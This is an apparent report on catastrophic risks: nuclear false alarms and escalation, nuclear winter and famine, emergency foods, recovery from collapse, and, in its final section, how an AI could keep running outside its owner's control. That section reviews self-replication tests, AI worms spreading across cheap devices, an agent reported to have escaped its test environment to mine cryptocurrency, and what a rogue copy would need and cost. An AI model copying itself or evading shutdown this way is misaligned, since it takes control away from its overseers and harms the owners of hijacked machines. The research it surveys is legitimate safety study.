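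Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Soviet satellite-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983, a tense time three weeks after the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner. Shortly after midnight, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, but he reported a false alarm instead. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches, and the software that should have filtered this out had failed. His superiors later reprimanded him for an incomplete logbook (Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*).

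Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and more senior officers might also have noticed that radar showed no missiles, so war might not have followed even if he had passed the warning on. But he stopped the alarm at the first step, and it's not reassuring that so much depended on who was working that night and on a decision he later described as partly a gut feeling.

The second case involved a real rocket, which American and Norwegian scientists launched from Norway on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, it resembled a missile from an American submarine that could have reached Russia in about ten minutes. The scientists had notified Russia in advance, but the message never went up the chain of command, according to NTI's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase*. The alert reached President Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase used to authorise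 a nuclear launch. Officers tracked the rocket and saw it heading out to sea, and Yeltsin could probably also see that the satellites showed no mass attack from the United States.

A former CIA official called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig gave it "three out of 10" and suggested that the briefcase episode might have been staged the next day, while the Russian nuclear expert Vladimir Dvorkin saw no danger (BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026)). The sceptics seem closer to the truth, since relations were good and a lone missile would have been a strange way to start a war. Preventing the alarm would have required someone to forward the notification, not better sensors.

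### Minutes to decide

If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the leader of the target country might have about ten minutes to decide how to respond. Officers first have to detect the launch, check it and brief the leader, and any order to retaliate has to reach the crews in time for their missiles to leave before the attack arrives. Missiles from a nearby submarine might leave almost no time to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. An American president can give the order without anyone else's agreement.

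The pressure to launch quickly comes mostly from missiles in silos, which an attacker can find and destroy. A country with submarines at sea could wait until warheads had exploded and still retaliate. Taking silo missiles off high alert would therefore remove much of the danger from false alarms. Opponents worry that in a crisis both sides would race to put them back on alert, and that an attack might kill the leaders or cut their links to the submarines. These are real problems, but a country could adopt a policy of waiting without disabling its missiles, and this seems clearly safer than relying on leaders to judge a warning correctly in ten minutes.

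Hotlines let leaders ask each other what is going on. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the following year. In May 2025, after four days of fighting, senior Indian and Pakistani officers agreed by telephone to stop. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In the first ten minutes of an apparent attack, a leader may also have no time to call, or no reason to believe the reply.

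### Deterrence or luck?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the major powers have not fought a full-scale war with each other. Believers in deterrence think it explains this record. They point out that nuclear-armed rivals have had many disputes of the kind that used to lead to large wars, and that their leaders have repeatedly backed away. They also argue that because every false alarm has ended harmlessly, the system probably has more safeguards than dramatic accounts suggest.

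Others think the world has been lucky. On 27 October 1962, the US Navy dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine near Cuba to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, later concluded that luck had prevented nuclear war.

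Fear of retaliation gives leaders a very strong reason not to start a nuclear war on purpose. It does much less to prevent one that starts by mistake, and keeping missiles ready to retaliate quickly makes mistakes more dangerous.

Researchers have tried to put numbers on the risk. The engineer Martin Hellman (2008) counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a crisis like the Cuban one, and one of them did. He guessed that such a crisis has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to nuclear use, which then has a 10% to 50% chance of becoming a full-scale war. Multiplying these gives 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Luisa Rodriguez (2019) combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters. The office of US Senator Richard Lugar surveyed arms control specialists in 2005, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and skilled forecasters for a 2024 report. Converting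 the survey answers to yearly rates gives:

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale US–Russian war after a Cuba-like crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
| Rodriguez | US–Russian nuclear war | 0.38% |
| Rodriguez | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
| Lugar survey, average | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 3.4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Nuclear catastrophe killing over 10 million people | 0.24% |
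| Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters | The same | 0.05% |

The estimates vary partly because they cover different events, and a single terrorist bomb is more likely than a war that kills ten million people. Most of the remaining variation comes from judgement, because nobody has data on how often a nuclear crisis turns into a nuclear war. The 81 years without a nuclear attack since 1945 are evidence against only the highest of these rates. At a constant 3.4% a year, the chance of going that long without an attack would have been about 6%.

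Even the middling estimates add up to a large risk over decades. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 5%. The real rate surely rises during crises, so preventing crises may matter as much as handling them well.

### Stopping after the first use

A nuclear war could in principle stop after one or two explosions, but only if leaders were alive, in contact with each other and in control of their forces. Each would have to believe the other was willing to stop, and at least one would have to accept being hit without hitting back harder. Attacks on command centres would make all of this more difficult.

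Nobody knows how likely leaders are to keep a nuclear war limited, because nuclear weapons have been used in war only by the United States in 1945, when no other country had them. In a 1983 American war game called Proud Prophet, limited strikes led to an all-out exchange, according to the strategist Paul Bracken. A game is weak evidence about what frightened leaders would do in a real war, but there is little better evidence.

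The Pentagon plans to put more emphasis on limited nuclear strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the senior official for defence policy, wants options in proportion to what the United States has at stake in a regional war. Supporters of a larger arsenal reply that limited threats are credible only if the United States would also win at every higher level of escalation. Neither theory has been tested in practice. Smaller options might keep a war small, but might also make a president more willing to start one.

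### Missile defence and shelters

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect it from long-range missiles, and they have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. If each had a 55% chance of success, firing four at one warhead would stop it about 96% of the time, and the 44 interceptors would be enough for 11 warheads. This assumes that the interceptors fail independently, but a decoy that fooled one would probably fool all four.

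Such a system might stop a small North Korean attack, but it could not stop Russia, which can launch well over 1,000 warheads. A far better defence that destroyed 90% of 1,000 warheads would still let 100 through. Israel shot down most of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at it in June 2025, but dozens landed. A country can endure that only if the warheads are conventional. Missile defence can also prompt rivals to build more of the weapons it is meant to stop. Zhang thinks the size of China's future arsenal will depend heavily on what defences the United States builds.

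Shelters are more useful than their Cold War reputation suggests, mainly against fallout, the radioactive dust that can drift hundreds of kilometres from an explosion. Fallout's radiation weakens about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth of its level at one hour, and after two weeks about a thousandth. People who stay in a basement or the middle of a large building for those first days can avoid most of the dose.

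Switzerland has about nine million shelter places, roughly enough for its whole population, and Finland has about 4.8 million for 5.6 million people. These could save many lives if bombs fell on neighbouring countries, but they would do much less for people close to an explosion. Many Finnish shelters serve as car parks or sports halls in peacetime, and the rules allow 72 hours to get them ready, so they suit a war that follows weeks of tension better than a surprise attack. After leaving the shelters, people might also face several years of failed harvests.

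## Feeding survivors and rebuilding after a global collapse

A nuclear war could kill more people in countries that no bomb hit than in the countries that fought it. If enough soot from burning cities rose high enough, it would dim the sun, cool the ground and ruin harvests around the world for years. Researchers call this a nuclear winter. A very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could also darken the sky, so stored food and emergency crops would help in all three cases.

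### How smoke and dust ruin a harvest

How long the cold lasts depends mostly on how high the particles get. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 12 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so particles can stay there for years. Soot tends to climb because sunlight warms the black particles, which heat the air around them, and the rising air carries them up. Scientists saw smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rise this way, spread around the world and last for months.

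Volcanic eruptions cool the planet mainly through sulphur dioxide, which forms a haze of acid droplets that reflects sunlight. Most of the haze falls out within two or three years, but soot from a large nuclear war might stay in the air for more than ten. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago threw up dust, sulphur and soot, and about 75% of known species died out.

Mild cooling can ruin harvests. The eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 cooled the world by less than 1 °C on average, but crops failed in New England the next summer and farmers had to sell animals they could no longer feed. Grain needs enough warmth to ripen before the first frost, so a slightly cooler summer can destroy a harvest instead of slightly reducing it.

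### Estimates of the famine

Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues (2022) put six amounts of soot into a climate model. They ran the resulting weather through models of crops and fisheries, then estimated how many people each country could feed. Five of the soot amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the sixth represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies.

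| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
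| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Calories from the main crops fall by 7% in the smallest case, by up to 50% with 47 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90% in the largest case, where farmland cools by almost 15 °C at the worst point. The famine figures are out of the 2010 population of the countries studied, which was 6.7 billion.

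These figures assume that countries stop trading food, use up their stocks in the first year and go on planting the same crops. Ending trade without any war would, by the same method, leave about 5% of people without food, or roughly 350 million. That is more than in the smallest war, where the model also assumes that people eat half of the grain that animals would have eaten. However, if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The number of deaths therefore depends as much on what governments do as on the weather, except in the largest case.

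The model also leaves out factors that would make matters worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser. Soot also damages the ozone layer, so the returning sunlight would contain more ultraviolet. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) warns of more sunburn and skin cancer, and of further harm to crops and livestock.

### Would the soot rise high enough?

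A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, doubts that the smallest war would cause a nuclear winter. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) simulated the fires instead of assuming how much soot they would send up. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed it. When the team placed 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres, they got much the same cooling as earlier studies. The Los Alamos group and the earlier researchers therefore disagree more about how cities burn than about how the climate responds.

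The Rutgers researchers and their colleagues objected that the simulated city contained too little to burn. The simulation used a suburb of Atlanta, which is much less dense than Indian and Pakistani cities. According to *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020), the simulated area was around a country club. They also argued that the simulated wind was too strong for a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw air in from all sides, and that the simulation ignored the heat released when water vapour in the smoke condenses into cloud.

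In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos researchers added runs with more fuel and said the surface wind in their model was below the firestorm threshold. They argued that firestorms are unlikely in cities built mostly of concrete, but agreed that the effect of condensation needed more research. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps (2022) then found that firestorm smoke needs the heat released by condensation to reach the stratosphere. Their finding seriously weakens the Los Alamos result for any city that has a firestorm, but it does not show which cities would have one. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 caused a firestorm, while the bombing of Nagasaki did not.

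*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020), a study from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that cooling depends heavily on how much fuel burns. Simulated fires that burned 10 kilograms of material per square metre caused no global cooling. With 160 kilograms per square metre and 100 fires at once, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface, but the effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

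At the request of the US Congress, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review included no new modelling and did not estimate how likely a nuclear winter is. The committee found that the least certain steps between a war and its effects include the fires, their smoke and the response of human societies, and that the uncertainty builds up from one step to the next. It also thought that many older studies had assumed unrealistically large wars. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's largest case. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, that war would produce nearly 70 million tonnes, which would still cause a terrible famine.

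The committee recommended running different models on the same scenarios and measuring the smoke from burning buildings. No federal agency had set up a research programme by October 2026, according to *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a Stanford lecture by Brian Toon, one of the scientists who first described nuclear winter. A panel of 21 scientists will report in 2027, in the first UN study of its kind since 1988. For now, severe cooling after a large war seems likely enough to justify preparing for it, but the case for a global famine after 100 small bombs is much weaker.

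### How long the grain would last

The world harvests about 3 billion tonnes of cereals a year and has about 900 million tonnes in storage when a new harvest begins. At the normal rate of use, these stocks would last just under four months. About half of them are in China.

The grain would go further if people ate it themselves, since more than a third of the world's cereals go to animals and a large additional share goes to fuel and industry. A person living on grain alone would need about 600 grams a day for 2,100 kilocalories, so today's population would need about 1.8 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, the stocks would last six months, and a normal harvest would feed everyone with 1.2 billion tonnes left over.

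If the harvest fell by 7%, the world would still have far more grain than it needed. If it fell by half, the remaining 1.5 billion tonnes would cover about 80% of everyone's needs, and other crops could probably make up the rest. But a 90% loss would leave only 300 million tonnes, enough for two months. Three such harvests plus all stored grain would total 1.8 billion tonnes, enough for one year out of three. Diverting animal feed can prevent a famine after a moderate loss, but it does much less after an extreme one because there is little feed left to divert.

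In *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) did this calculation month by month and country by country for the case with 150 million tonnes of soot. Most of them work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that promotes emergency foods. The table gives the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day if everyone else got nothing. Each row adds a measure to those above it.

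| Measure | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 15% | – |
| Divert biofuel crops after 6 months and feed after 12, and cut waste | 29% | 52% |
| Save stored food for the coldest years | 37% | – |
| Always feed people before animals and fuel plants | 51% | 69% |
| Produce replacement foods | 68% | 109% |

The most effective early measures need no new technology, but governments would have to act fast. If they left it to the market, farmers might go on feeding grain to animals for 6 to 12 months. Rivers and colleagues therefore think giving people priority over animals may require laws drafted before the disaster. They also call their results an upper bound on survival, because the model leaves out fighting, hoarding, economic collapse and damage to infrastructure.

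### Foods that need little sunlight

The simplest way to replace lost harvests is to grow hardier crops in warmer places. Farmers in the tropics could switch to potatoes, sugar beet, wheat and rapeseed. In the ALLFED model, this would raise global crop output in the coldest year from 11% to 17% of normal. The switch would take about ten months to affect harvests, and farmers would need seed for crops that many of them had never grown.

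Seaweed tolerates cold and dim light, and farms could be producing substantial amounts six months after a disaster, according to *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022). It could supply at most about 10% of people's calories, because it is hard to digest and contains a lot of iodine. People already farm and eat it on a large scale, so the difficulty would be expanding fast enough. Builders would have to add 2,100 square kilometres of farms a day, which would take 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope, but factories made only about 224 tonnes of rope a day in 2016.

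Greenhouses made of plastic sheeting and simple frames would add a few degrees of warmth. The ALLFED plan includes 190 million hectares of them, nearly the area of Mexico and more than a hundred times the area covered now. Growers already understand greenhouses well, but the food would cost more than ordinary crops, so the people who most needed it might not be able to buy it.

Two other foods need no farmland. Converted paper mills could break wood and straw down into sugar, a process Germany used during the Second World War. But converting hundreds of mills within months is untested, and people cannot live on sugar alone. Bacteria that feed on natural gas could supply protein. *Methane Single Cell Protein* (2022) estimates that factories could meet the world's protein needs in 2.5 to 4.5 years, at a retail price of $3 to $5 per dry kilogram. Companies already sell this protein as animal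 feed, and a plant in Chongqing, China, can make about 20,000 tonnes a year. Feeding everyone 50 grams of protein a day would take roughly 10,000 plants of that size.

In the ALLFED model without trade, each of these foods would feed only another 2% to 6% of people. Most would become available after the first year, by which time some countries would have run out of stocks. Still, the research and pilot plants needed to prepare them would cost an estimated $30 million to $300 million in total, which is very little for a chance of feeding hundreds of millions of people. Pilot projects would also show which production estimates are wrong.

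### Would trade and public order fail first?

Critics of these plans mostly accept that the foods are possible, but doubt that a world in famine could produce and share them. Governments restricted food exports during the rice price spike of 2007–08, in the first months of COVID-19 and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when shortages were tiny compared with those a nuclear winter would cause. If a few large exporters banned exports, others would probably follow.

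Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled what would happen to trade in the four main crops. With 37 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, most countries would lose between half and all of their imports, because exporters such as the United States, Canada and Russia lie so far north. Australia would be the last major wheat exporter, and the wheat trade would nearly end if Australia stopped selling. Rice would hold up better, since India, the largest exporter, would stay fairly warm.

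These results may be too optimistic, because the model cuts each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest. In the model, a country that normally exports 30% of its grain and loses 30% of its harvest would still sell 70% of its usual exports. In reality, it would have nothing left to export unless its own people ate less.

Order within countries might break down too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that societies have built their food, water, power and financial systems for efficiency and linked them tightly, so even a limited nuclear exchange could overwhelm governments far from the explosions. Emergency foods are especially vulnerable to such a breakdown. A gas-protein plant, for example, needs steel, electricity, a gas supply and engineers who are still coming to work.

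People often cooperate in disasters, and some governments have managed food shortages well. During the Second World War, Britain introduced rationing and price controls and moved farmland to staple crops, and its poorest people ate better than before. But Britain was still importing food, its government was intact and its people expected the war to end. A government that told its people two-thirds of them could not be fed would be in a very different position. The best argument for preparing replacement foods may be that governments are more likely to keep trading and sharing if they believe there will be enough food for everyone.

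### Islands as refuges

Some islands might do much better than the rest of the world. The surrounding ocean stores heat and keeps winters mild, and the Southern Hemisphere would get somewhat less soot from a nuclear war in the north. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2022) compared 38 island countries and found five that could probably feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

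New Zealand normally produces far more food than its five million people eat, but much of it is milk and meat. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023) found that wheat and carrots were the frost-resistant crops that could feed the population from the least land. At current production levels, the country's frost-resistant crops would fall 26% short of its needs even without a nuclear winter, and 71% short in a severe one. Farmers could close the gap by planting more of these crops or by keeping some animals on frost-resistant grass, so the problem looks solvable if the government plans ahead.

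Keeping machinery running would be harder. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports all its petrol and diesel, along with most of its medicines and spare parts. Tractors could stop within months of the last tanker's arrival. The country would also have to decide what to do about refugees, who might arrive in large numbers from Asia and elsewhere. Australia has more land and more industry, but the estimate that it would have plenty of food depends largely on how one model treats spring wheat.

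### Asteroids and eruptions

Asteroid impacts are the one hazard of this kind that people have learned to prevent. Astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which could threaten harvests worldwide, and expect none of them to hit Earth in the next century. They have found fewer than half of those more than 140 metres wide, which could destroy a region. NASA plans to launch a space telescope in 2027 to find most of the rest. Comets from the outer solar system are harder to guard against, because astronomers might see one only a year or two before it arrived.

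NASA tested a way to deflect asteroids on 26 September 2022, when its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a body about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid. The spacecraft weighed less than 600 kilograms and was travelling at about 6 kilometres a second. Dimorphos had taken nearly 12 hours to complete an orbit, and the impact shortened that by 33 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of more than 73 seconds.

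DART's impact changed Dimorphos's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres a second, so warning time is crucial. Moving an asteroid by the radius of the Earth, about 6,400 kilometres, requires changing its speed by roughly 2 centimetres a second if this is done ten years ahead, or 20 centimetres a second if done one year ahead. These figures ignore orbital effects, which usually reduce the change needed. An asteroid a kilometre wide would weigh about 300 times as much as Dimorphos, so deflecting it would take far more than one DART.

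Large eruptions are much more likely than large impacts. Rivers and colleagues cite yearly odds of about 1 in a million for an impact that would block enough sunlight to cause famine, and 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcanic eruption. Smaller eruptions can also do global damage. Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani (2022) put the chance of a Tambora-sized eruption this century at about one in six. They found no large, coordinated programme to prepare for such eruptions, whereas NASA spent more than $300 million on its DART asteroid-deflection test alone.

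The neglect is partly understandable, since nobody knows how to stop an eruption. Monitoring can save people nearby, as it did before Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, when scientists' warnings led to the evacuation of tens of thousands. But the sulphur still cooled the world by about half a degree, so preparing for an eruption mostly means preparing for bad harvests. In *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history* (2026), Jehn wants governments to include such disasters in their national risk assessments, agree on emergency trade rules in advance and fund pilot projects in replacement foods. These steps would also help after a nuclear war, which makes the lack of spending harder to excuse.

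### Would a collapse lead to extinction?

Luisa Rodriguez (2020) asked whether the survivors would die out if all of this failed and most of the world lost its governments, industry and trade. She considered disasters that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of humanity, and thought even the worst was very unlikely to lead directly to extinction. Losing 99.99% of today's population would still leave about 800,000 people, far more than a species needs to avoid dangerous inbreeding.

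She argues in part that survivors would inherit a great deal. One day's food for everyone alive today would feed 800,000 people for 27 years, if it kept that long and they could reach it. Survivors would also have tools, seeds, livestock and libraries, and time to learn to farm. The argument holds well for a pandemic that kills quickly, but less well for a famine, because starving people eat the stored food before they die, and may eat the seed grain and breeding animals too.

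The survivors would also be scattered. If they lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all 800 would be only about 0.03%. But that figure holds only if the groups' fates are independent. If there were a 5% chance of something that killed every group, such as ten years without a harvest or a disease that had spread worldwide, the chance of losing them all would be at least 5%, however many groups there were.

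Haydn Belfield (2023), in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*, is less confident than Rodriguez that humanity would recover. More conflict might follow a collapse, since some surviving states might still have nuclear or biological weapons and old enemies, and a weakened population would be less able to withstand a second disaster. A world that did recover might also end up with much worse governments. The economist Robin Hanson (2008) thinks survivors of a severe collapse might have to go back to hunting and gathering, and suggests stocking refuges with that in mind.

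History gives more reason to expect that survivors would recover farming than that they would rebuild industry. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans in the 14th century, and European civilisation carried on. People in several parts of the world invented agriculture independently within a few thousand years of each other, so survivors who already had domesticated crops would probably farm again. An industrial revolution has started independently only once, in Britain, and every country that industrialised later could learn from earlier examples. A single case can't show whether industrialisation was likely or a fluke.

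### A second industrial revolution

Britain's industrial revolution ran on coal that miners could dig near the surface, and much of that coal is gone. The science writer Lewis Dartnell (2015) thinks that industrialising without coal would be very difficult, though perhaps not impossible. Charcoal can replace coal in making iron, as it still does in parts of Brazil, but producing it takes a lot of forest. Water wheels and windmills can drive machines and generate electricity, but a society starting to rebuild would struggle to get enough heat from them to make steel, cement and glass in bulk.

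The world still has about a trillion tonnes of known coal reserves, however. They would last more than 3,000 years at the rate Britain mined coal in 1913, its busiest year, when it produced 292 million tonnes. Much of the coal is too deep for people with hand tools, but some of the largest deposits, in places such as Wyoming and south-eastern Australia, lie in thick seams close to the surface. A second industrial revolution might therefore begin somewhere other than Britain. The philosopher William MacAskill gives the possible need for coal in rebuilding as one more reason to leave easily mined deposits in the ground.

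Oil would be a bigger problem. The well that started the American oil industry in 1859 was only 21 metres deep, and drillers have emptied most deposits that shallow. A rebuilt society might have to go from coal to electricity with few cars or aircraft in between. But it would need less fuel to produce metal than Britain did when it industrialised, because ruined cities would contain huge amounts of steel, copper and aluminium, and melting scrap takes much less energy than smelting ore. Fuel shortages seem more likely to delay recovery by centuries than to prevent it.

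## How an AI could keep running outside its owner's control

An AI needs computers to run, so people could in principle stop a rogue AI by switching off the computers it runs on. They would first have to find the machines, which would be much easier if they were all in one company's data centre than if they were a million television boxes in people's homes.

### What a copy would need

To keep working after its owner had tried to stop it, an AI system would need:

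- Model weights, either its own or another model's. An agent built on a private model, such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's best, would need stolen weights, or would have to switch to an open-weight model that was probably less capable.
- Hardware with enough memory to hold the weights. For large models this means AI accelerators, which are chips built for the kind of arithmetic that AI models use.
- Money to rent the hardware, or stolen access to someone else's.
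- A way for copies to coordinate. Copies could spread without one, as ordinary computer worms do, but they could not pool money or divide up work.

Researchers described this possibility well before any model came close to it. In May 2023 Google DeepMind and other AI researchers proposed a threat model called self-proliferation, as *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) recounts. In this scenario, an AI earns money, acquires computing power, copies and improves itself, and then earns more. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, described a similar threat in 2024, which it called "rogue replication", and found no decisive barrier to a population of such AIs growing large.

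*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem to two conditions. An AI can support itself financially if its expected income at least covers its running costs. It can persist if new copies start faster than people take old ones down. If the AI runs on hijacked machines, their owners pay the running costs, so only the second condition matters.

### Three places a copy could run

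An agent is easiest to stop when its model is still on its developer's machines. The software that carries out its actions may be on a customer's computer, but every step depends on an answer from the developer's data centre. If the developer closes the account or takes down the model, the agent stops. This assumes the developer knows what is running on its own hardware. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, METR reported in May 2026 that models could start small rogue deployments inside the companies that develop them.

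Copies on rented or hijacked servers would be harder to stop, because no single company could switch them all off. Each server's owner could still shut it down, but the owners might be in dozens of countries, and a copy on a rented server could look much like any other customer's program. Investigators would have to identify the machines and then persuade or compel each owner to act.

If copies of an AI were running on ordinary devices, such as home computers and television boxes, there would be no data-centre operator to ask to shut them down. Millions of people would have to unplug devices that still seemed to work. Cutting the network might be the only quick way to stop the copies from spreading and acting together, but the devices would keep running, and someone would have to remove the copies before reconnecting the devices.

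### What tests of self-replication have found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that the institute published in 2025. RepliBench splits replication into separate skills: obtaining weights and computing power, copying a model onto that computing power, and keeping the copy there. On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

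The tasks were simplified, and a real attempt would have to complete all of them in a row without anyone noticing. If four steps each had an independent 60% chance of success, all four would succeed only 13% of the time.

Palisade Research, another non-profit, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). It told agents to break into deliberately insecure computers, install a model on them and run it. In some trials, the new copy then had to do the same to the next machine. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Open-weight models could also complete the process against simple targets, though less often.

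Researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere built a prototype worm that ran its AI model on the chips of the machines it had taken over. About 37% of full attacks succeeded, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 467*. At that rate, a copy of the worm that made three attempts would produce more than one new copy on average, which is enough for an outbreak to grow. Real targets would presumably be harder, and defenders would start fixing them once they noticed the attacks.

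*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two experiments on cheaper hardware that Anthropic published in October 2026. In one, researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it slowly.

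In the other experiment, the researchers planted an AI worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. It had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not complete the sequence. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the smaller models' success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%.

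Anthropic expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 before the new year, and thought a worm built on them would then double its number of infected devices every few days. If that number doubled every three days, one infected device would lead to a million in about two months. At 15 boxes per copy, a million boxes could run about 67,000 slow copies of Gemma 4.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps. The two experiments were separate, so Anthropic did not show a small model spreading across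 real television boxes. These are good reasons to doubt the timetable but weaker reasons to dismiss the danger, since many real devices are also badly protected and small models are improving quickly.

### How much the evidence supports

Reviews of the evidence have drawn more cautious conclusions about AI capabilities than the newest tests suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models could not reliably complete key steps such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated the report's conclusion that current capabilities were not enough to cause a loss of control.

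Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies they assessed had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. It covers only models available up to mid-2025, before most of the improvement in Palisade's results. Uuk and colleagues point out that no responsible researcher would run the most realistic test, letting an AI loose on the real internet. Some doubt will therefore remain however capable models become.

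The tests also give little indication of whether an AI would try to replicate without instructions. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models doing so spontaneously, and Palisade's researchers think current systems may lack any lasting motivation to copy themselves. But researchers linked to Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. A person could also set up a self-copying AI on purpose. Even then, it would count as a loss of control if its creator could no longer stop it.

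### What one copy would cost

The weights that Palisade's agents copied took up about 119 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running one copy would take two. In mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour to rent, according to the transaction index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Two would cost about $921 a week.

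Larger models need far more. The table assumes that each parameter takes up one byte, and ignores the extra memory that a model needs while it works:

| Model | Size of weights | H100s per copy | Rent per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copied in Palisade's test | 119 GB | 2 | $921 |
| A model with 1 trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 13 | $5,984 |
| A model with 5 trillion parameters | 5,000 GB | 63 | $29,000 |

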